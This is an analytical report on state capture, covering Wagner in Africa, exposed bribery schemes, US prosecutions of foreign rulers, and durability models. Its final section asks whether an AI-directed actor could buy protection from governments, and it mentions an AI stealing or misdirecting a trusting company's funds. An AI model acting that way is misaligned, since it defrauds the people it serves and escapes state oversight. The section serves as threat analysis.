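In September 2019, Wagner sent roughly 200 men to fight Islamist insurgents in Cabo Delgado, a gas-rich province in northern Mozambique. They took heavy casualties and pulled back within about three months, though the Stimson Center suggests they left for good in 2020. Kimpel (2025) writes in *Markets in Violence* that the men were poorly prepared, had little support from the Russian state and faced South African competitors whom Mozambique's military elite preferred. The government hired one of those competitors in 2020 and brought in Rwandan troops in 2021.

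Mali had fewer alternatives. Its military rulers brought in Wagner in late 2021, for about $10 million a month according to American officials, and then broke with France and the UN peacekeepers. In July 2024, Tuareg separatists and jihadists killed dozens of Wagner fighters near the Algerian border. Wagner stayed until June 2025, when the Russian defence ministry's Africa Corps replaced it. Moscow probably made the change more because it wanted control after Wagner's 2023 mutiny than because of the defeat.

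Africa Corps has fared worse. On 25 April 2026 jihadists and separatists launched an offensive in Mali in which a car bomb killed the defence minister at his home, and the jihadists announced a blockade of the capital, Bamako, according to Global Rift's *The Sahel's Juntas Promised Security. They Delivered a Siege* (2026). Government forces also lost the northern city of Kidal. Afrik's *Mali : Dioura, Sévaré, Kidal… les armes russes ne suffisent plus à tenir* (2026) reports that attackers killed more than 100 soldiers at Dioura in September. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) describes attacks on a post at the edge of Bamako and on a drone base. The army and its Russian allies re-entered Kidal on 6 October, only after the separatists had withdrawn, according to allAfrica's *Malian Army Retakes Strategic City of Kidal After Tuareg Separatists Withdraw* (2026).

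Mali's ruler, Assimi Goïta, has responded by relying more on Russia. Africa Intelligence's *Iyad ag Ghali's coalition and Goïta brace for a decisive showdown* (2026) described increased support from Moscow in June, and in late October Goïta shook hands with Vladimir Putin there. He was still in office on 3 December, when he spoke in Bamako about the limits of mediation by traditional chiefs (Amoussou, *Lutte antiterroriste au Mali*, 2026). Mozambique could dismiss a failing protector because others were available, but Goïta has driven most of his alternatives away, so failure has so far made him more dependent on Russia.

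### How long a deal with one ruler lasts

Many bargains depend on one person staying in power. If a ruler has the same chance *h* of losing office every year, the chance that a deal with that ruler survives *n* years is (1 − h)ⁿ. With a 15 per cent yearly risk, half of such deals end in a little over four years, and about 44 per cent last five years (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44).

| Yearly chance of losing office | Deals surviving 5 years | Deals surviving 10 years |
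|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 15% | 44% | 20% |
| 25% | 24% | 6% |

The 15 per cent figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one for an insecure ruler. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) lists 457 coup attempts, heavily concentrated in certain countries, of which 227 succeeded. Jackson and Rosberg counted 41 successful coups in 22 African countries by mid-1981, which is roughly 9 per cent per country per year if those countries had been independent for about 21 years on average. That rate is somewhat too high as a forecast, because it leaves out countries that had no coups. But rulers also lose office through elections, illness and forced resignations, which the rate does not include.

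Rulers also become less likely to lose power the longer they have held it, according to Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle's *Of Time and Power* (1991). Mali's first transitional government lasted nine months after the coup of August 2020, according to Revista Española de Defensa's *Malí* (2026), while Goïta, who removed it, has lasted more than five years. If the yearly risk were 25 per cent for a ruler's first two years and 10 per cent afterwards, a deal with a new ruler would have a 41 per cent chance of lasting five years, and a deal with one who had already survived two years would have a 59 per cent chance. The risk eventually rises again as rulers age. Guinea's President Conté died two weeks after BSGR received its permit.

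A deal can outlast the ruler who made it. Executive Outcomes kept its contract through two changes of ruler in 1996, although the second new ruler cut its fee. If successors keep four deals in ten, the yearly risk of collapse falls from 15 to 9 per cent and the five-year survival rate rises from 44 to 62 per cent. If they keep none, adding a separate 10 per cent yearly risk from all other causes would reduce the survival rate from 44 to 26 per cent.

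### Why some bargains last

Having several protectors can help a buyer a great deal if any one of them is enough. If three protectors each have an independent 15 per cent risk of losing office each year, the chance that at least one is still in office after five years is 83 per cent. If the buyer needs all three, the chance is only 9 per cent. But protectors in the same capital tend to lose power together. In Guinea-Bissau, the four men in the corner of the traffickers' whiteboard all died within four months.

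Wagner has survived in the Central African Republic partly because President Touadéra depends on its fighters and can't replace them. Executive Outcomes seemed just as hard to replace, but Kabbah let it go, perhaps because he had a peace agreement and the prospect of Nigerian troops and thought he no longer needed it. For the bargain to last, the ruler has to believe that the protector's service is irreplaceable, which is harder once the protector has defeated the enemy.

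A great-power patron can supply weapons and diplomatic cover that no ordinary firm could buy. The Stimson Center argues that Wagner needed such backing to thrive, and Wagner's failure in Mozambique, where it had little Russian support, is consistent with this. But patrons have their own plans. Russia helped Wagner enter Mali and then replaced it there, so the backing secured Russia's position better than Wagner's. A patron may also be unwilling to fight if another great power uses force.

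Shared guilt helps hold an arrangement together when everyone involved would suffer if it became public. BSGR's later payments to Mamadie Touré, if they were for her silence, are an example. In Peru, Montesinos's videotapes gave the politicians he had bribed a strong reason to stay loyal. But the tapes were just as dangerous to him, and when a television channel broadcast one in September 2000, his network collapsed within weeks. Shared guilt also protects an arrangement only if the people who could expose it would incriminate themselves by doing so. Singirok was hiding a payment he had received from an arms dealer, but it hadn't come from Sandline, so he could expose Sandline's contract without revealing the payment.

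## How are secret arrangements with governments exposed?

People who strike illegal bargains can't enforce them in court, so they often keep records to hold the other side to its word. The traffickers in Bissau kept a whiteboard, and Vladimiro Montesinos in Peru kept videotapes. Such records can expose the arrangement if an outsider gets hold of them. Other arrangements come to light through foreign regulators, leaked bank files or physical traces, such as a crypto mine's electricity use.

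### The Kouri tape

Montesinos's tapes helped keep the people he bribed loyal. McMillan and Zoido point out that the tapes also protected his job, because President Fujimori couldn't fire a man whose tapes could destroy him. Montesinos told some of his visitors that he was filming them, presumably because the threat worked only if they knew about it.

One visitor was Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman who took $15,000 a month to change sides. At a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September 2000, another congressman, Fernando Olivera, played a tape of Kouri taking the money. It isn't known how the tape got out of Montesinos's office. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, and told Fujimori to be patient because they had the press under control.

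Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief, had bribed the television channels that had most of the audience. But Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers, had never taken his money, and it repeatedly showed a tape of him bribing Alberto Kouri, a congressman. The bribed channels soon showed it too. McMillan and Zoido suggest that too many people knew about the tape for the other channels to ignore it. Kouri probably spread the news further by going on television to claim that the money was a personal loan.

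Within days Fujimori called new elections and said he wouldn't run. On 19 November he resigned from a hotel in Tokyo (Conaghan 2005, *The Permanent Coup*). Police in Venezuela later arrested Montesinos, who had had plastic surgery to disguise himself. More than 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges over his network. In August 2002 Switzerland returned about $77.5 million of his money, according to Antykorupcja's *Prawa ręka Fujimoriego*.

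### The banana bribe

A secret deal between United Brands, the successor to United Fruit, and a Honduran minister came to light because an American regulator asked a question on a hunch. In April 1974 Honduras imposed a 50-cent tax on every 40-pound box of bananas exported. The company shipped more than 30 million boxes from the country that year, so a full year's tax would have cost it about $15 million. That August the Honduran economy minister met company representatives at a Miami hotel and offered to lower the tax for $5 million. They settled on $2.5 million in two instalments, and the tax fell to 25 cents.

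*Bribery Beyond Borders* (Wirz, 2025) traces the first $1.25 million from a Paris account to a Swiss bank. The company recorded it in its books as a cost of European sales.

On 3 February 1975 the company's chief executive, Eli Black, jumped to his death from his 44th-floor office. Stanley Sporkin ran enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. He told a young investigator, Ralph Ferrara, to find out why. Ferrara questioned the company's executives for a day and learned about its debts and hurricane losses, none of which were illegal. Finally, he asked whether anyone had been paying bribes in Latin America. They said no. The next morning the company's lawyers came back to correct the answer, because lying to an SEC investigator is a crime.

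The bribe might still have stayed secret. American law didn't clearly forbid bribing foreign officials, and the SEC had already agreed, at the State Department's request, not to publish what it knew about the aircraft maker Northrop's payments abroad. United Brands asked for the same secrecy.

Accounts differ on how the State Department responded. Wirz says that for weeks it quietly agreed with the company that publicity would do too much diplomatic damage. William Rogers, the department's senior official for Latin America, told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that it had refused to help. Rogers's *Briefing Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs* includes a note, written as the story was breaking, saying the department had "just learned" of the bribe. But he had drafted the memorandum on 28 March, twelve days before the story appeared, so the note looks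 like an attempt to protect the department.

By then Stephen Sansweet of the *Wall Street Journal* had heard about the bribe from a friend. He and two colleagues confirmed it through contacts in Washington and published the story on 9 April. The SEC sued United Brands that afternoon. *It's Bananas* (Vasil, 2020) explains that the suit accused the company of hiding the payments from its investors, since the SEC couldn't sue it for the bribery itself.

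Honduras set up a commission, which asked senior officials for access to their foreign bank accounts. The head of state, General Oswaldo López Arellano, refused, and the army removed him on 22 April. His refusal doesn't prove he took the money, and a Honduran spokesman said in May that he had turned it down.

### Congo Hold-up

In the Democratic Republic of Congo, reporters eventually obtained the files of BGFIBank, a Gabon-based bank that opened a Congolese subsidiary in 2010. President Joseph Kabila's sister owned 40 per cent of the subsidiary, and his adopted brother, Francis Selemani, became its deputy head in 2012 and later its chief executive.

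*Inside the Congo Hold-Up* (Dell'Osso, Hollenbach and colleagues, 2025) describes how employees and auditors had been raising concerns almost from the start. In 2011 an employee warned superiors in writing about dealings with a company under American sanctions for its ties to Hezbollah. In 2016 Jean-Jacques Lumumba, the new head of the credit department, took his concerns about several accounts to Selemani and was reportedly threatened with a pistol. He fled to Europe and gave documents to the press with the help of PPLAAF, a group that protects African whistleblowers.

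In a far larger leak, PPLAAF and the French news site Mediapart later obtained more than 3.5 million of the bank's documents, and their partners began publishing on 19 November 2021 under the name "Congo Hold-up". According to PPLAAF (2021), almost 100 people from 18 countries worked on the files. They found that at least $138 million of public money had passed through the bank to companies owned by Kabila's inner circle.

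With so many files, reporters could check the bank's excuses against its own records. In 2016, for example, Congo's electoral commission borrowed $25 million from the bank, apparently without needing to. About $1 million of the fees went to Sud Oil, a company owned by Kabila's sister and Selemani's wife. When auditors questioned the payment two years later, a bank employee produced an invoice for petrol, but Sud Oil had not sold fuel since 2011. Congo Research Group's *Sud Oil, Kwanza Capital, and the Kabila Family* (2022) adds interviews in Kinshasa to the documents, including some with tax officials and former bank employees.

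Bank records show where money went more clearly than why. The Sentry traced $55 million from foreign sources into a shell company during a minerals deal between Congo and Chinese state firms, and concluded that the money was apparently meant for Kabila and his entourage. This looks very much like bribery, but transfer records don't show what the payer got in return. Kabila dismissed the reports as "unfounded accusations", according to the BBC's *DR Congo data leak*.

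### Tracing Wagner's companies

Several sources together exposed the Wagner Group's business in the Central African Republic. In June 2019 *The Guardian* reported on internal documents from the organisation of Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, including a map that rated his team's progress in each African country from one to five, with the Central African Republic at five. The documents came from the Dossier Center, an investigative group funded by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of Vladimir Putin. That funding is a reason for caution, but other evidence has since confirmed how deeply Wagner was involved in the country. In August 2019 CNN linked Prigozhin to Lobaye Invest, a company with rights to look for gold and diamonds there.

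Other investigators worked from public data. Aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, and volunteers collect the signals. The Russian newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* used such records in 2019 to follow a private jet linked to Prigozhin around Africa and the Middle East. Satellite images showed industrial works at Wagner's gold mines, though such images can't show who owns a mine or where its gold goes. The Sentry published a photograph from May 2022 of a presidential guard commander wearing Wagner's insignia in Bangui, which is hard to reconcile with the official claim that the Russians were civilian instructors.

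Trade data was much more useful for exposing Wagner's timber business than its gold business. Exporting logs requires trucks, a port and a foreign buyer, all of which leave paperwork, and in 2022 researchers used company and export records to connect the logging firm Bois Rouge to Prigozhin's network. The Ndassima mine may produce roughly five tonnes of gold a year, which would take up only about a quarter of a cubic metre and can leave the country on a few private flights.

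This reporting has been dangerous. In July 2018 three Russian journalists, Orkhan Dzhemal, Alexander Rastorguev and Kirill Radchenko, went to the Central African Republic to make a film about Wagner for an outlet that Khodorkovsky funded. Gunmen ambushed and killed them near Sibut. Russian and Central African officials blamed robbers. The Dossier Center later published phone records suggesting that a local gendarme had followed the journalists while in contact with a man who worked for Prigozhin. The records are strong evidence of surveillance but don't establish who ordered the killings.

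Sources inside banks and governments also take great risks. A Congolese court sentenced two whistleblowers from another bank, Afriland, to death in their absence.

### How long exposure takes

The table counts from the earliest clear date for each arrangement to the first strong public evidence of it.

| Arrangement | Began | Public proof | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kouri's bribes, Peru | April–May 2000 | September 2000 | 4–5 months |
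| Montesinos's filmed bribes, Peru | by May 1998 | September 2000 | at least 2 years 4 months |
| United Brands, Honduras | August 1974 | April 1975 | 8 months |
| Kabila family's bank, Congo | 2010 | November 2021 | about 11 years |
| Wagner's mining, Central African Republic | January 2018 | August 2019 | about 1½ years |

These delays are a poor guide to how long a secret usually lasts, because the table can't include deals that nobody has found. Suppose 100 deals begin in the same year and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposure every year. After ten years, about 40 are public, with an average delay of about five years, but the average for all 100 is 20 years.

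The aftermath of the banana bribe suggests how much can stay hidden. The SEC Historical Society writes that once officials started looking, "one industrial giant after another came under scrutiny". By 1977, more than 400 American companies had admitted to questionable payments. One was Castle & Cooke, which owned United Brands' main competitor in Honduras and whose president had called the Honduran bribe "deplorable" when the story broke.

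### Does exposure end capture?

The governments of Honduras and Peru fell soon after the stories came out, but both rulers were already in trouble. In Honduras, López had lost command of the armed forces at the end of March 1975 to younger officers who wanted faster land reform. News of the bribe gave them a reason to remove him from the presidency. Time's *A Record of Corporate Corruption* says the disclosure "helped bring on" the coup, which seems about right. In Peru, Fujimori had just won an election that many people considered rigged, and his majority in Congress depended on members he had bribed that spring.

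Each country also had someone ready to use the proof: the colonels in Honduras, and an opposition congressman and a small television channel in Peru. Foreign pressure had probably helped the congressman and the channel to keep operating. Conaghan describes how the United States and the Organization of American States pushed Fujimori to restore elections and a congress after he seized full powers in 1992. To keep up the appearance of democracy, he had to tolerate some opponents.

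Rivals and a free foreign press weren't enough in Congo. Kabila had left office almost three years before the leak, and his successor, Félix Tshisekedi, had broken with him. According to Africa Briefing, the justice minister wrote to the prosecutor the day after publication began. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the authorities had confirmed an inquiry. But in 2025 Dell'Osso and colleagues saw little political will to tackle corruption, and the bank was still operating and even expanding. A new government has less reason to use such evidence if its own members benefit from the same weak controls.

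A Congolese military court sentenced Kabila to death in his absence in September 2025 for treason and war crimes connected with the M23 rebels, according to International IDEA's *Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2025). Many observers thought the trial was political.

The leak has been more useful to one of Congo's creditors. FG Hemisphere, a fund that buys unpaid government debts, used it in a lawsuit in Maryland. Congo Virtuel reports that a judge there has let the fund freeze homes worth about $4.15 million until the court decides whether Selemani bought them with stolen public money. Selemani denies the claims.

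President Faustin-Archange Touadéra of the Central African Republic had invited Wagner in, so he learned nothing new when the arrangement was exposed. Bad publicity gave him little reason to dismiss Wagner's fighters, because the opposition parties had no troops, the armed rebels were already fighting him, and Wagner was keeping those rebels out of the capital. Western sanctions followed the investigations and may have contributed to Wagner's withdrawal from logging, where it depended on foreign buyers who could check sanctions lists, but it kept its gold mines.

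Capture can continue after a government falls. In 1978 another coup in Honduras, reportedly financed by the cocaine trafficker Juan Ramón Matta Ballesteros, removed López's successor. The banana bribe had a more lasting effect in the United States, where it helped persuade Congress to pass the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977. That law made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, and prosecutors later used it against the hedge fund Och-Ziff over its dealings in Congo. But in February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a pause in its enforcement, so a company's risk of prosecution depends partly on who is president.

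## When do great powers break a captured state's protection?

The United States can use its bribery law against companies that pay for protection, but three legal rules shield the officials who take the money. First, their government must consent to any arrest by foreign police on its territory and to any extradition, the formal handover of a suspect. Second, many countries won't extradite their own citizens. Third, some officials have immunity from foreign courts. A sitting head of state has status-based immunity, which rules out any foreign criminal trial. Former leaders and lesser officials have only conduct-based immunity, which covers acts they carried out in an official capacity.

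The United States has got round these rules several times since 1989, with methods ranging from a fake drug deal to a full invasion.

### The yacht off Guinea-Bissau

Guinea-Bissau was unlikely to extradite General António Indjai after he led the 2012 coup. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) therefore tried to lure him and Rear Admiral Bubo Na Tchuto, the former navy chief, into international waters, where it could act without the country's consent.

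The DEA (2013) describes two sets of recorded meetings that began that summer. Informants posing as traffickers offered Na Tchuto shiploads of cocaine. He said the timing was good because the coup had left the government weak, and asked for $1 million per tonne. Other informants posed as FARC guerrillas and asked Indjai's associates for storage and anti-aircraft missiles. About half a tonne of a planned four-tonne shipment would go to customers in the United States and Canada. The American share gave prosecutors in New York a basis for charges, although most cocaine passing through Bissau went to Europe.

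According to a Reuters investigation carried by Channels TV, the DEA caught Na Tchuto on 2 April 2013, a month later than planned because its yacht, seized in an earlier case, kept breaking down. Na Tchuto first sent his aides out alone, but an undercover agent angrily insisted on dealing with him in person. He came aboard hours later, expecting champagne, and armed agents rushed out of the hold. They had planned to fetch Indjai next but didn't because it was nearly dark. Several sources instead told Shaw that Indjai had grown suspicious and pulled out at the last minute.

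Guinea-Bissau's government called the arrest a kidnapping and said it had happened in the country's own waters, which the DEA denied. The prosecution went ahead, and Na Tchuto pleaded guilty in 2014, cooperated, and received four years in prison (Pierson and Raymond, *Guinea Bissau's ex-navy chief sentenced in prison in U.S. drug case*, 2016). One of his aides got six and a half years (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Na Tchuto was due to be released and deported home in April 2017 (AFP, *US to deport ex-navy chief drug trafficker to Guinea-Bissau*, 2016).

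Shaw found that the immediate effect in Bissau was that trafficking stopped or shrank to storing drugs already there. But Indjai was still head of the army, and the UN's envoy wanted him calm enough to allow elections. At the envoy's request, the US ambassador said that nobody would arrest Indjai as long as he stayed in Guinea-Bissau. Juridical sovereignty still protected him at home from the United States, which had just charged him with drug trafficking and aiding terrorists.

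Indjai lost his command in 2014 but remained free. The Pulitzer Center's *The Bissau Corridor* (2022) describes a February 2020 photograph of him on the steps of the presidential palace, beside a new president who had taken office with the army's support. In 2021, the United States offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest and conviction. Reporters who went looking for him learned that he was moving between his farms.

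### Honduras hands over a former president

The United States gained custody of Juan Orlando Hernández, president of Honduras from 2014 to 2022, by requesting his extradition. He was an American ally for most of his time in office. Washington accepted his disputed re-election in 2017, and his government extradited more than twenty accused traffickers. Meanwhile, prosecutors in New York were gathering evidence that other traffickers were paying him.

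At Hernández's trial in 2024, former mayor Alexander Ardón testified that the Mexican trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán had given $1 million to Hernández's 2013 campaign through the candidate's brother Tony. An American jury had already convicted Tony of trafficking. Devis Rivera, a former leader of the Honduran gang the Cachiros, said he had paid Hernández $250,000 through one of Hernández's sisters. An accountant described seeing Hernández accept about $25,000 from another trafficker. Prosecutors said that in return, traffickers got protection from arrest and extradition, and police officers guarded some of their cocaine. The prosecutors estimated that the conspiracy had moved more than 400 tons.

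Ardón and Rivera had both admitted to dozens of killings and hoped for shorter sentences. Some of the evidence was written. Honduran police had seized a trafficker's ledgers, which listed payments beside the initials "JOH". Hernández testified that he had fought traffickers and denied taking their money. The jury convicted him of conspiring to import cocaine and of weapons offences, and the judge sentenced him to 45 years.

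The legal obstacles to extraditing Hernández were gone by early 2022. He lost his status-based immunity when his term ended that January. The Honduran constitution had once forbidden the extradition of citizens, but in 2012 the Honduran Congress, with Hernández as its president, had allowed it for drug cases. The United States requested his extradition less than three weeks after he left office. His successor, Xiomara Castro, came from a rival party and had no reason to shield him, and Honduras extradited him to New York in April.

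On 28 November 2025, President Donald Trump announced a pardon for Hernández, saying the former Honduran president had been treated unfairly. Honduras was two days from an election in which Trump was backing the candidate of Hernández's party. Hernández left prison on 1 December, after about three years and seven months in American custody.

### The invasion of Panama

Manuel Noriega commanded Panama's armed forces from 1983 and ruled through civilian presidents whom he could replace. US prosecutors later acknowledged that the Army and the CIA had paid him about $320,000 between 1955 and 1986, while his lawyers put the figure at $10 million.

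In February 1988, grand juries in Florida charged Noriega with protecting Colombia's Medellín cartel in return for bribes. The Reagan administration tried sanctions, then offered to drop the charges if he gave up power, but the talks failed. In May 1989 he annulled an election that the opposition candidate, Guillermo Endara, had evidently won. On 16 December Panamanian soldiers shot and killed an American marine officer at a roadblock.

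Four days later the United States invaded with about 27,000 troops, nearly half of whom were already stationed in Panama to guard the canal. The invasion killed 23 American servicemen. The US military counted 314 Panamanian soldiers and 202 civilians dead, though some estimates put civilian deaths in the thousands. Noriega hid in the Vatican's embassy and surrendered on 3 January 1990.

President George H. W. Bush claimed a right of self-defence, citing the danger to 35,000 Americans in Panama. He also wanted to restore democracy, protect the canal treaties and bring Noriega to trial. The US government also cited the consent of Endara, who had taken the oath of office on an American base around the time the attack began. His consent was unusual because he held no power until the troops gave it to him. The UN General Assembly voted 75 to 20 to condemn the invasion as a flagrant violation of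 international law.

None of this helped Noriega in court. Since *Ker v. Illinois* in 1886, American courts have generally been willing to try a defendant regardless of how he was brought before them. The courts also denied Noriega immunity. In 1997 an appeals court noted that the US government clearly opposed immunity, that Noriega had never been Panama's constitutional leader, that Panama had not asked for immunity on his behalf, and that the charges concerned his private enrichment.

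The invasion destroyed Noriega's army but did not end the drug trade. In 1991 auditors at the US General Accounting Office reported that trafficking through Panama might have doubled since Noriega fell.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, 36 years to the day after Noriega's surrender, American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas. The raid involved more than 150 aircraft. Venezuelan officials said about 100 people died, and Cuba said the dead included 32 of its officers. No Americans died. Unlike in Panama, the United States left the ruler's government in place.

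American prosecutors first charged Maduro in 2020. They accuse him of conspiring with traffickers and armed groups to send thousands of tons of cocaine to the United States. An early version of the case described a cartel with Maduro among its leaders, but the indictment published after his capture described a patronage system run from the top. Such a system is closer to Shaw's elite protection network than to a gang that had bought a president. In October 2026 prosecutors added a charge of conspiring to torture prisoners, including Americans, according to ABC News' *Venezuela's Nicolas Maduro pleads not guilty to torture* (2026). Maduro and Flores deny all the charges against them.

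The US government described the raid as a law enforcement operation with military support. Many governments and international lawyers called it an illegal use of force, because Venezuela hadn't attacked the United States or agreed to the operation, and the UN Security Council hadn't authorised it. A New York court's arrest warrant doesn't make it legal to bomb Caracas. But under the *Ker* rule an illegal capture doesn't normally prevent a trial, so immunity is the more promising defence.

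Maduro's lawyer, Barry Pollack, argues that no American court has ever tried a foreign leader whose country recognised him as its sitting head of state when he was charged. Pollack also argues that conduct-based immunity should apply even if status-based immunity doesn't, because the charges concern conduct while Maduro was in office (ABC News, *Maduro seeks to have charges dismissed under immunity claims*, 2026).

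Prado (2026) reports in *Fiscalía de NY usa silencio del "Rodrigato" para pedir que se rechace* that prosecutors replied on 30 November. They say that the United States hasn't recognised Maduro as president since January 2019, and that the US president, not the courts, decides on recognition. They add that Venezuela's present government hasn't claimed immunity for him, and that trafficking and torture aren't official functions.

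These arguments closely follow the Noriega ruling but are weaker here, because Noriega never held the presidency, while Maduro occupied it for more than a decade and many governments recognised him. The argument from Venezuela's silence is especially weak because Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, became acting president only because American troops removed him, and she depends on Washington's goodwill. Lee (2026) notes in *Maduro in Court* that the Justice Department has supported immunity for Rodríguez in a civil case in Florida. In practice, a ruler's immunity in American courts depends heavily on whether the American president wants it respected.

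That deference will probably defeat Maduro's claim of status-based immunity. The conduct-based claim is harder to predict, because ordering the detention of opponents looks more like an act of government than taking bribes does. Judge Analisa Torres has scheduled a hearing for 17 December (Torres, 2026, *New York Prosecutors Strengthen Case Against Nicolás Maduro and Cilia Flores' Immunity*), and the trial is due to begin on 14 June 2027.

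In Venezuela, Maduro's deputy, Rodríguez, was still governing with American approval eleven months after the raid. She has restored diplomatic relations with Washington, broken off in 2019. In October she promised elections but gave no date (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*). American officials want her to overhaul the supreme court and the electoral authority, then step aside for elections in 2027 (Rivera, 2026, *Trump Anticipates Delcy Rodríguez's Exit from Venezuelan Presidency by 2027*).

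### Why some rulers and not others?

Harm to the great power explains who gets charged. New York prosecutors brought similar charges against Hernández, a friend of Washington, and Maduro, an enemy. China obtained Chen Zhi from Cambodia after years of scams that hurt Chinese citizens.

Drug trafficking does not explain well who gets seized or freed. Trump released Hernández, whom a jury had convicted in a case involving more than 400 tons of cocaine, and 33 days later sent troops to capture Maduro, who had not been convicted. Domestic politics and foreign policy explain these decisions much better. Maduro was hostile to the United States, governed a country with enormous oil reserves and was unpopular with an important group of voters in Florida. The pardon helped a friendly party in Honduras. Noriega had protected traffickers while he was useful to the CIA, and Washington turned on him once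 he became an embarrassment.

A great power's use of force may even benefit a captor, as the 1954 coup in Guatemala benefited United Fruit.

The amount of force an intervention requires matters less than one might expect. The United States could have overpowered Guinea-Bissau's army far more easily than Venezuela's, yet in pursuing Indjai it went no further than a sting on a yacht offshore. Some American diplomats feared that even the sting would start a coup or a fight within the army, according to Channels TV. The United States had too little at stake in the country to justify that risk. The force required does affect the choice of method, however. Bush already had thousands of troops in Panama and removed the whole regime. Trump avoided an occupation by dealing with Maduro's deputy, which makes such a raid easier to repeat.

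A rival patron also offers less safety than its client might hope. Russia and China had lent Maduro money, and Russia had sold him air defences, but neither fought for him. Cuban officers died fighting for him. Touadéra's position in the Central African Republic may be stronger because Wagner's fighters are already there, and killing them could lead to a clash with Russia. This is hard to test because the United States has never had much reason to attack him. A rival's patronage can also increase the danger by giving a great power a strategic motive to attack that it would otherwise lack.

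### Does enforcement deter anyone?

The five men's fates differ so much that a ruler could draw almost any lesson from them:

| | US charges made public | US custody began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noriega | February 1988 | January 1990 | 17 years served in the US, then prison in France and Panama |
| Na Tchuto | April 2013 | April 2013 | Four-year sentence |
| Indjai | April 2013 | None by April 2022 | Free on his farms in 2022 |
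| Hernández | April 2022 | April 2022 | 45-year sentence, pardoned in 2025 |
| Maduro | March 2020 | January 2026 | Awaiting trial |

Those who think enforcement is too selective to deter can point out that the table includes only three national leaders in 36 years, one of whom went free. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin's review of research on ordinary crime, finds that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence. Guinea-Bissau also fits their view, since its large cocaine seizures of 2019 came six years after the sting, and Indjai was back at the palace in 2020.

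The opposing argument is that being captured is so terrible for a ruler that even a small chance of it should matter. In the earlier model, a secure ruler needs $10 million a year to leave a $50 million mine alone. Suppose this ruler would pay $200 million to stay out of an American prison. If protecting the buyer brings a 2 per cent yearly chance of capture, the expected loss is $4 million a year and the shorter time in office adds $0.8 million, so the minimum payment rises to $14.8 million. At a 0.2 per cent chance, it rises only to about $10.5 million, which the buyer would hardly notice.

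The severity of an attack deters rulers who have a specific reason to expect one. Rodríguez has behaved as if she has such a reason, but her concessions on diplomacy and elections don't show whether officials have stopped protecting traffickers. The officers in Bissau stopped moving cocaine when they thought the DEA might come back. A ruler on good terms with Washington, or one whose clients harm nobody powerful, has much less reason to fear an attack.

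Criminal charges can also make a guilty ruler cling to power. The charges cover what he has already done, so he gains little by abandoning his clients, and leaving office exposes him to extradition, as happened to Hernández. Noriega refused to step down even when the Americans offered to drop the charges, perhaps because he doubted that an American promise would protect him once he had no army. Maduro stayed in office for almost six years after his first indictment.

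## Could an AI-directed actor buy and keep such protection?

Nobody has reported a case of an AI system buying protection from a government. For an AI to succeed, five things would have to happen: it gets money, it reaches officials through humans, it strikes a deal with them, the deal lasts long enough to be useful, and stronger states don't end it. Even if each had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about one in three.

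Experiments in 2025 and 2026 bear on the first three, though on a tiny scale. Most involve agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or placing orders to pursue a goal.

### Getting the money

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, gives AI agents real businesses to run. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) put total sales from its seven vending machines at a little over $14,000, before costs. In spring 2026 the company opened a shop run by an agent called Luna, which was given $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent called Mona, which runs a café in Stockholm, had sold about $5,700 of food and drink by early May and had less than $5,000 of its budget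 left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

Another startup, Skyfall AI, has done better with online businesses. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the three small companies its agents run has more than doubled its monthly revenue. The second company's revenue was 3 per cent below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. A human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

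Banks have to identify their customers, which is an obstacle for an AI, but cryptocurrency doesn't require a bank. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent that promoted the joke token in its wallet until the value passed $1 million. Another agent tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, and an attacker tricked a third into handing over $100,000. Governments can also seize cryptocurrency, as the United States did with bitcoins held by Chen Zhi of Prince Group.

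The earlier estimate for a small, poor state was about $1 million a year for tolerance and tens of millions for protection. A lucky agent could already pay for a year of tolerance, but none of these businesses could come close to paying for protection. AI can probably earn more than they suggest, because shops are a hard way to make money and Luna began on a model well behind the best available by late 2026. An AI could also steal, or misdirect the funds of a company that trusted it. This premise is the most likely of the five to become true soon.

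### Reaching officials

AI agents can already hire people they have never met. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Mona, a café's AI agent, advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. Mona also obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, so an AI has dealt successfully with officials, though only over lawful requests. But each of these agents had the backing of a human company. Andon Labs legally employs the staff of Luna, a shop's AI agent, and PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* notes that Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, which legally required a human notary.

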